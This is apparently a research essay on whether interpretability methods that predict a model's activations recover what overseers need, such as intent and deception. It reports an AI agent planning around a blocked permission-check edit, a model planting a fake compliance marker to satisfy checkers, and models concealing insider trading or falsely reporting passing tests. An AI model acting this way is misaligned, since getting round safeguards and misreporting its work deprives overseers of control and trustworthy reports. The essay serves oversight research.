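# Does Predicting a Model's Activations Find the Variables Its Overseers Need?

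## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the study of what information an AI model holds while it runs and how that information leads to its output. It is useful to people who oversee AI systems because what a model says is an unreliable guide to why it acts as it does. A large model computes millions of internal numbers for every page of text, far too many to read, so every interpretability method has to select a small set of variables to show people. Some methods favour the variables that best allow a second program to predict what the model will compute or write next. Overseers want particular facts, such as whether the model intends to deceive them, and there is no obvious reason why the variables chosen for prediction would be the ones that reveal those facts.

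The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case that illustrates the difficulty. An early version of the model was working as a coding agent that could run commands and edit files by itself. It tried to add to a script a flag that switches off permission checks, and a separate safety classifier blocked the edit. The model acknowledged that the block was right, but then planned a way around it. It would omit the flag, leave a place in the script where a setting could restore it, and add a comment telling the user to restore it at launch. While the model wrote that comment, internal variables that Anthropic's researchers had labelled as evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, although the text mentioned none of these.

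The question was whether the agent was trying to subvert a safeguard. A second tool, which turns the model's internal state into sentences, produced a milder description, in which the task "legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic concluded that the labelled variables reflected that the model was circumventing a check, but did not show that it thought this was wrong.

Anthropic found those variables with a method that compresses the model's internal state and then reconstructs it. Suppose an overseer instead watches the same agent with a tool that lists the few variables most useful for predicting the next stretch of code. "Adding a launch-time setting" and "writing a comment" would both help the prediction. "The agent means to sabotage this" would be listed only if it improved the prediction beyond what the plainer variables already give. That improvement may be small, because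 competent sabotage looks like ordinary code.

### Activations, features, probes and bottlenecks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it computes a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and this vector is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that many of the experiments use, the list has 4,096 entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the layers as writing to a shared running total, the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it:

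$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information already at this one. Because each layer adds to the stream, a fact computed early can stay there for use in a later layer or at a later word.

A single entry in the list seldom means anything on its own, because it may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, which they call features. Barez and colleagues define the word strictly, requiring that a feature's activation both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. In looser everyday usage, researchers call whatever variable their method extracts a feature, and test afterwards whether it has a causal role in the model under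 study, the subject model.

To build a probe, someone decides in advance what to look for, gathers labeled examples, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest probe is linear: it takes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers and turns the total into a score. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes to monitor AI agents, and their choice of label shows how hard the overseer's variables are to define. They trained on "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, because "deception" usually includes the agent's intent and they wanted to avoid the philosophical uncertainty that comes with it. They also needed a working definition of belief, so their training data mostly uses cases where the conversation itself contains clear evidence of the truth.

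Without labels, a method needs a bottleneck, a limit on how much information its features may carry, to make its variables few and readable. The bottleneck may cap how many features are active at once, or require all the information to pass through a short written description. Without a bottleneck, the method could simply copy the whole activation, which would not help a human reader understand it.

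### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

The most widely used method of this sort is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network with two halves. An encoder $E$ turns an activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder $D$ multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The list is longer than the activation: an expansion factor of eight turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 possible features. Training minimises

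$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big], \qquad z = E(h)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the subject model's activations on a large body of text. The squared term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The term $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that sum. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction less accurate.

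Counting active features would measure sparsity more directly than summing their strengths. But almost every small adjustment to the network leaves the count unchanged, so the count has no slope for the training procedure to follow. With the sum, the network could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing each direction's length at one.

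If a feature at right angles to all the others is present with strength $a$ and the network records it as $z$, its share of the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero when $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the network records a feature of strength 3 as 2.5 and drops a feature of strength 0.4. Barez and colleagues call the under-recording shrinkage. Newer designs avoid it. A top-k SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest strengths, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150, and does not penalise their size. Both designs select features by how much of the activation they account for, regardless of what the subject model does next or what an overseer would like to know.

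### What a method can be trained to predict

Rebuilding an activation is only one possible goal. Methods differ in what they must get right, and the main targets are these:

- The same activation. SAEs do this, and crosscoders do it for several layers at once from one shared set of features. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) do it through a written description, so that words are the bottleneck.
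- Later layers. A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP block from its input, and a cross-layer transcoder predicts the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.
- Activations at later tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, split each activation into a part that they can infer from earlier tokens and a new remainder, a method they call Temporal Feature Analysis.
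- Later text. The tuned lens maps a middle layer to the subject model's own probabilities for the next token, and Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train a decoder to continue a passage of web text from a few features.
- Answers about behaviour. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model on activations paired with questions and answers about what they encode.

The first item is a reconstruction objective, and the others are predictive objectives, some more strictly than others. Huang and colleagues also trained hybrid SAEs, whose error term compares the subject model's output probabilities before and after the rebuilt activation replaces the original. Such an SAE may reconstruct an activation badly where the error doesn't affect the output. Probes are not on the list because a person supplies their target. The Jacobian lens is not on it either, because researchers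 calculate it from the subject model's derivatives. It measures how a change in an activation would shift later output.

How far ahead the target lies also matters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) separates direct features, which affect only the prediction of the next token, from pre-cached ones, which the model computes now for use in predicting later tokens. Researchers tell them apart by altering a feature and observing which predictions change. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, most features at either end of the scale from direct to pre-cached related to programming or the formal structure of the text. *ParaScopes* (2025) studies a related question, how much future text a model's activations already encode. An intention to sabotage would presumably be pre-cached much of the time, since it need not affect the next token until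 the model acts on it. Keeping it would then do little to help a method that only has to predict the next token.

### Four questions in place of one

Whether the predictive variables and the overseer's variables are the same is too broad a question to test. Four narrower questions can replace it, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

1. Does the method keep the overseer's variable at all?
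2. Does it separate that variable from its correlates, the things that usually occur alongside it?
3. Is the description that people read correct?
4. Do the answers hold in the cases that matter, which may be rare or absent from the training data?

A fact can be present in the activations and still fail to get through the bottleneck, so a feature list that doesn't include "sabotage" is weak evidence that there is no sabotage. The evidence is weaker still because the list changes between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare and context-specific ones vary a great deal, and a sabotage feature would probably be rare. In the survey's hypothetical example, a team that has examined 30% of a model's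 computations and found no deception circuit has learned nothing about the other 70%.

Correlates already cause problems in practice. Anthropic used SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) to scan transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and flagged those where a feature peaked in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Some features had fired only because the model was reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it, and the researchers had to filter those groups out. One case that remained after filtering is harder to interpret. A task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. As it considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model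 represented getting around an implied restriction as morally wrong. But the feature might respond to any makeshift departure from what was asked, and a single episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A feature's label is a guess. Researchers, or a language model they use, read the passages that activate the feature most strongly and write down what those passages have in common. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. The label fits every passage examined but does not correctly describe when the feature activates.

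Free-text explanations are richer but no easier to verify. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test whose instructions forbade macros and Python scripts. Claude Mythos Preview used Python anyway and put a variable named No_macro_used=True in its code. Its visible reasoning didn't mention an evaluator, but the natural language autoencoder's explanation of its activations included the phrase "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". If this is true, it is close to what an overseer would want to know. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody can check such an explanation directly, because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. The researchers instead have a second copy of the model rebuild the activation from the explanation, and they test the explanation by how well the rebuilt activation matches the original.

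The last of the four questions concerns both evidence and method. Features that an SAE learned on ordinary text may fire unreliably on unfamiliar inputs, and a monitor built on them gives no warning when that happens. Labelled data also has gaps. Models rarely deceive without prompting, so Hollinsworth and colleagues had to create most of the 163,016 transcripts they used to train their probes. About three quarters come from existing datasets with follow-up questions added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. For others, they ran deception games, instructed or pressed models to lie, or had a model continue a long conversation in which the assistant had already misbehaved. They describe the result as largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning. The probes still worked well on coding agents carrying out hidden side tasks, but those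 agents had also been told to do so.

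## What overseers want to know: intent, deception and goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on knowing falsehoods partly to avoid having to define intent, but overseers can't always avoid defining it. A model that states a falsehood as part of a plan needs a different response from one that does so out of habit, since a model with a plan may behave well whenever it expects a test.

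Definitions of deception differ mainly in what they require the deceiver to believe or intend. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) requires only that an AI systematically cause false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe a falsehood to achieve some outcome.

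Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals to separate strategic deception from simpler kinds. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop. A dog that whines to be let into the garden may mislead its owner about why it wants to go out, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A researcher can test the dog by making the owner plainly sceptical. If the dog keeps whining anyway, it is probably following a habit. They think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably like the dog.

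### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this kind of test into a definition. An agent intended an outcome of its action if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

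The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, the one-agent case of a structural causal game. This is a diagram of variables with arrows for direct causal influence, plus a function that sets each variable from its causes and some random noise. Some variables are chance events, one is the agent's decision, and others are utilities, numbers that the agent tries to make large. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for making the decision. With $U$ as total utility, and leaving one refinement aside, the agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

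$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set would do. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if someone held the variables in $Y$ at the values they take under the actual policy. The requirement that no smaller set would do keeps out side effects such as Alice's car. The refinement limits the holding to particular circumstances, so that luck does not count as intention. A recommendation algorithm may profit when a user falls asleep with a video running, but it did not intend this if the user would have slept whatever it recommended.

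Observers of an AI model rarely know its beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which checks whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every intervention (setting a variable from outside) and departs from its fallback policy only for a strict gain. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

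The behavioural test can mislead because a prompt that guarantees an outcome often gives the model other information too. In one trial with OpenAI's GPT-4, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help, which seems right. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Here the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or shifted the model's balance between helpfulness and caution.

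### Agents that adapt and goals that predict

Only an agent can have intentions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips the wrong way. Going right wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times in ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not adapt when the pipe gets wider.

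The definition excludes some systems that people describe as having goals. A thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room, but the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Most policies produced by reinforcement learning, or training by reward, are also not agents by themselves once training stops. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes closer to qualifying, because it adapts to the information in its prompt.

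MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach and score a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. For a single decision $D$ in a situation $s$, with $n$ possible actions, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(D\mid s)-\log\tfrac1n\Big],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}$$

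Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the gain in predictive accuracy over a uniform guess. $\beta$ represents competence at pursuing the goal. At zero the predicted agent acts at random, and at high values it nearly always takes the best action. Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, with utility +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which predicts the two moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always runs away from it, because $\beta$ may be negative.

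MEG depends heavily on which variables the observer considers. Any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the observer allows a rich enough set of utility functions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore mean little. MEG also covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones that happened to fit the observed behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a further difficulty for behavioural measures, because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal.

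### The same sentence from four agents

An earlier paper by Ward and others joins intention to belief. In the summary that *The Secret Agenda* (2025) gives, to deceive is to communicate a false belief intentionally without holding it oneself. Suppose a coding agent writes "all tests pass" in its report to a user, who must decide whether to merge the code. Four different agents might write that sentence:

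| Agent | Tests | Log the agent read | If the log had shown the opposite | If the user would believe in a pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | pass | pass | reports a failure | leaves the line out |
| Mistaken | fail | pass (out of date) | reports a failure | leaves the line out |
| Deceptive | fail | fail | still reports a pass | leaves the line out |
| Habitual | fail | fail | still reports a pass | still reports a pass |

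Suppose the deceptive agent gains 10 if the user merges the code and loses 1 for writing a false line. Writing the line yields 9, while leaving it out yields 0 because the user then opens the log and does not merge. If the user were certain to believe the code had passed anyway, leaving the line out would yield 10. This is at least 9, so by the inequality above, the agent intended the user's belief. The line also makes the report longer. But if the report were going to be that long anyway, leaving the line out would still yield 0, so the agent did not intend the extra length.

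The truthful agent also intends the user to believe that the tests pass. The deceptive agent differs because it has read a log showing that they fail. Someone who has only the sentence and the test results cannot tell the last three agents apart. The two right-hand columns separate the honest, deceptive and habitual agents, and both describe things that did not happen.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a test like the one in the last column on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading system that had acted on an insider tip, and a manager asked whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities that the models gave to admitting and denying this. When the prompt described a manager who did not already know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and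 13 points higher in Qwen. A model that lied purely out of habit would show no such difference. However, the effect depended on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones.

Another of Shkolnikov's experiments shows that an overseer may look for a hidden variable that does not exist. Two models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The option they later said they had chosen varied from run to run. Every run had the same text, and so the same internal state, until the model named an option, so no choice specific to a run could have existed before then. When the prompt itself assigned a secret choice, both models recovered it in all 160 cases.

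### The case for prediction

If a system's intent consists in what it would do in other circumstances, prediction looks like the right way to find it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this idea its best-known form. His early essay *Intentional Systems* discusses a chess-playing computer. It is far easier to predict the computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by tracing energy through its circuits, which is possible in principle but would be "a pointless and herculean labor". Dennett calls the easier method the intentional stance.

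In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs and desires are more than a convenient fiction, because they summarize a system too complex to follow in detail and so make efficient predictions possible. He compared them to patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Small shapes called gliders travel across the grid, and an observer who tracks them can predict a good deal without following every cell. On this view, gliders are real patterns, and beliefs are real in the same way.

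Smith and colleagues similarly attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a related account from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. *The Point of No Return* (2026) goes further in practice by estimating the probability that a model will end up deceiving, which is itself a prediction and one an overseer would want. Its method cuts the model's written reasoning after each sentence and samples many continuations from that point.

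The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the opposing view, which *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes as the position that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause actions. If he is right, two systems could behave identically while only one of them held a given belief. If Dennett is right, there is no further fact about intent once every prediction comes out correct, including predictions about circumstances that never arise. A method that compresses and predicts would then look for beliefs and goals using the same standard that makes them real.

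### A test of whether models have beliefs in this sense

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one number can summarise what a model believes about an uncertain fact. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gives the higher average. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case. One question asked for a numerical probability, two for a likelihood on a five-step scale, and thirteen for a yes-or-no decision. Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model that weighs expected payoffs should give the same answer to a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1 as to an instruction to act if the probability is at least one third.

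They then fitted a latent belief $z$, a number between 0 and 1, to each case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability of answering yes follows

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The restriction to positive $\beta_j$ matters. A single real number could in principle encode any behaviour at all, but here a stronger belief has to make "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from a model's three likelihood reports and predicted its thirteen decisions, then did the reverse, on cases that they had kept out of the fitting.

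For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) and explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. The results were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second latent number or a more flexible curve brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the predictions also carried over to a new domain or a new way of posing the decision. For these models, the question about probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers together. However, a model's beliefs were not fixed. In a further experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, typically about half the variation in stated probabilities within a case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first.

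This is good evidence that strong models have beliefs in Dennett's sense, at least about questions put to them directly. It is much weaker evidence about intent, because the prompts supplied the decision and often the payoffs, so no one had to infer what a model wanted. The models also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues point out that goals are harder to infer in a language model because its beliefs and desires are both uncertain, whereas observers of an animal can assume that it wants food and safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions.

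### A pattern in behaviour need not be a variable inside

Smolin and Wilder looked only at outputs, so their $z$ might match a single direction in the activations or something more complicated. Interpretability researchers often hope that one internal variable stands for one intentional state (a belief, desire or intention). Refusal is an encouraging case, since some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers it. But an intentional state might combine several simpler states, or the model might store it in several overlapping forms that it uses for different phrasings.

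A harder possibility is that no part of the system represents the state. Smith and colleagues use the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent can exploit that tendency. Yet the program need not contain a variable for discovered attacks, because the search may find each one afresh. They also imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some replies would count as strategic deception because of their effects, but the table would store them in the same way as the others. Smith and colleagues don't consider either mechanism plausible for language models, but the examples show that behaviour can have a stable pattern without a matching internal variable. Dennett's theory allows for this because it requires only that the pattern be predictive.

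Looking inside a model may still help. Some intentional states seem to have usable internal traces. Shkolnikov cites work that recovers knowledge from a model's activations, and work that reports causal effects from steering them. Even if a state has no compact description, the whole network still implements it, and narrowing its location to half the network would be progress. Researchers can also study one state at a time without a general theory of how minds relate to mechanisms.

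One such plan is to look up the fact behind each statement a model makes and flag any mismatch. This may work for "Paris is in France", but it is less clear that a model stores anything comparable for "this safeguard is adequate". The plan would also miss a model that says whatever will please, without representing whether it is true. A probe trained on labelled examples avoids some of these problems, because it can find a useful signal without anyone knowing how the model implements deception. But someone still has to label the deceptive examples, usually by judging the model's behaviour. I think the objection therefore defeats the assumption that every intentional state has its own variable, but doesn't give us reason to expect that deception has none.

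### From a predictive pattern to a predictive objective

Even if Dennett is right that intent is a predictive pattern, a predictive objective may fail to find it. Success depends on the method's level of detail, what it has to predict, and the data.

Intentional descriptions are useful to observers who cannot follow the details. A decoder that receives a model's full activations can follow them, and may be able to predict the next stretch of text from thousands of small facts about syntax and topic, much as an engineer could in principle predict the chess computer from its circuits. A bottleneck forces the decoder to summarise, but a very narrow one may leave room only for the topic. By Dennett's argument, a useful description exists at some level of detail, but a particular training run may not settle at that level.

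The prediction target matters just as much. All four coding agents write "all tests pass", so distinguishing them doesn't help a method that only has to predict that sentence. It would help if the method also had to predict what each agent writes when the user has already seen the log. Smolin and Wilder obtained an interpretable belief partly because they chose 16 answers that all relate to the same fact, and ordinary text seldom contains such a set.

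Even with a suitable target, the data may not distinguish between rival accounts of what a system wants. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. On those levels, the agent would make the same moves whether it wanted the coin or wanted to reach the end, so predictive accuracy cannot favour either account. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places went for the coin. More data from the original levels would not have revealed this difference. A deceptive model poses the same problem if it behaves honestly in all the data used to train the interpretability method.

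Some ambiguity may remain even with ideal data. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. The person might believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the house. Several of these attributions may predict everything the person does, and there may be no fact about which is correct. This is harmless if the attributions predict the same behavior in every case an overseer cares about. But "the model wants to do the task" and "the model wants to pass the evaluation" might predict the same behavior only in the cases someone has observed, which would be dangerous.

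*Brainchildren*, a review in the Bactra Review of a book by Dennett, points to proofs that the smallest set of variables that predicts a process as well as possible is essentially unique. But the set is unique only for a given process and a given thing to predict. Whether it includes an agent's intent depends on whether intent makes any difference to that prediction.

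## What a predictor keeps and what it drops

Whether a predictor's variables include intent depends on how much the predictor can store. According to the theory, a predictor with unlimited memory needs to store every difference between histories that changes the future, however slightly, and nothing else.

### Grouping histories by their futures

Take any process that produces a sequence of symbols, such as text. Computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction, puts two histories of the process into the same group exactly when they give the same distribution over futures. It calls these groups causal states. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, write the group containing a history $\overleftarrow{x}$ as

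$$\epsilon(\overleftarrow{x})=\{\overleftarrow{x}' : P(\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{x}')=P(\overrightarrow{X}\mid\overleftarrow{x})\}$$

where $\overrightarrow{X}$ is the whole future and not only the next symbol. Someone who knows the current causal state can predict as well as someone who remembers the entire history. Any other grouping that predicts equally well takes at least as much memory. Despite the name, the definition refers only to prediction and leaves open what would happen if someone intervened.

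*Computational Mechanics*, which sets out the theory, describes a series of groupings that leads to the causal states. The first groups histories by the next symbol alone, and later ones look further ahead. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small process that shows why looking further matters. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After seeing "01", the observer can work out that the random bit comes next. After seeing "10", it is equally likely that the 0 was the random bit and another 0 follows, or that the 1 was the random bit and a 1 follows. The next symbol therefore has a one in two chance of being 0 after either history. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 if the history was "01", and has only a one in four chance of being 0 if it was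 "10". A predictor of only the next symbol can therefore treat the two histories alike at this step, but predicting the whole future requires distinguishing them.

A perfect predictor would therefore keep every variable that overseers need and that ever affects the text, such as a model's plan to sabotage next week's software release.

In a related approach, Littman and Sutton's *Predictive Representations of State* (2001) describes the state of a system by a list of predictions, each giving the probability of certain observations if the observer takes certain actions. The usual alternative, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), assumes a set of hidden states and tracks how likely each one is. Littman and Sutton showed that the list never needs more predictions than the smallest POMDP of the same system has hidden states.

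Conditional predictions fit the earlier account of intent. If a list of predictions included what a coding agent would write for a user who would believe the tests had passed anyway, it would distinguish the deceptive agent from the habitual one, even if no such user ever appeared. But someone would have to run that experiment, or infer its result from others, to fill in the entry.

Even a perfect predictor is guaranteed only to put histories with different futures into different groups. Each group also reflects the topic, tone, programming language and everything else that affects later text. The definition doesn't make intent a separate variable that a person could find and read.

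### Belief states inside a transformer

A language model predicts text, and a tool for interpreting it may predict the model's activations. The theory applies to both predictors, but most experiments have tested the first, by checking whether a network trained to predict the next token ends up holding the state that the theory requires.

These experiments use hidden Markov models (HMMs), processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the hidden state can still hold a belief state, a list $\eta$ of probabilities, one for each hidden state. On seeing token $x$, the observer updates it by

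$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one given state to another. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on an HMM called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64-number activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

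In Mess3, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so that process can't show whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. A second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that depends on both, has 36 distinct belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. So the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token, although it was trained only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues explain that such a distinction may matter for a later token, and the network could not recover it then if it had discarded it.

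For the second process, however, no single layer contained the full belief state. The researchers recovered it only by joining the activations of all layers. An interpretability tool that read only one layer would have missed part of it.

### Later experiments

The 2024 networks learned processes with three to five hidden states. Language has vastly more, and Shai and colleagues expected that a full belief about it would not fit into a model's activations, so models would have to compress it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that the architecture also matters, because attention modifies the ideal update and the geometry inside a transformer can therefore differ from the theoretical one.

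A predictor can save space by storing separate beliefs about separate parts of the world. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into one stream, in which each token encoded the outputs of all five. A joint belief about all five processes would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained network used about 10 and represented each belief in its own subspace. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, networks still learned the separate beliefs first, with some loss of accuracy, and added the missing dimensions later.

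This preference should help overseers, since a fact with its own subspace is easier to find. But the early, compact representation loses the relations between parts. Deception is also a relation, between what a model believes and what it tells someone, so a network might represent the belief and the statement long before it represents the mismatch between them.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to agents that respond to each other. A transformer trained on the joint record of two simulated agents kept a separate belief about each one. When the researchers replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with the belief from a different history, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This intervention didn't work for some other processes, and merging distinct symbols in the record could break the separation.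 Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint record of two streams can be described as two agents interacting, so the fact that such a description fits is no evidence that two agents produced the record.

Ordinary language models show similar structure. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters produced by 40 different HMMs, most of them invented for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the models predicted what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief instead did not bring the models' output any closer to the predictions that the first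 belief implied.

For most combinations of model and process, intermediate activations supported better predictions than the model's own final output, so an overseer has a reason to read activations as well as text. However, the interventions' effect on the output might come only from changing the next-token probabilities, which are one component of a belief state. Balcells and colleagues altered the rest of the belief and detected the change in later layers, but did not establish that the change affected predictions of later tokens.

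### The most compact description may be unreadable

A predictor can store the same information in many forms, and the most compact one may be hard to read. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, proved a version of this for the simulated worlds in which developers test AI agents before release. An agent in a simulation observes only how its actions lead to outcomes. If the same actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities in two simulations, no agent, however capable, can tell them apart, so the designer can choose the one that needs less computation.

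The usual way to shrink a simulation is to merge states that behave identically. This can leave some redundancy, because a state may duplicate a combination of other states without matching any one of them. Suppose a simulated box shows one of four lights, and each light fixes the answers to two questions:

| Light | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | yes |
| Blue | yes | no |
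| Green | no | no |
| White | no | yes |

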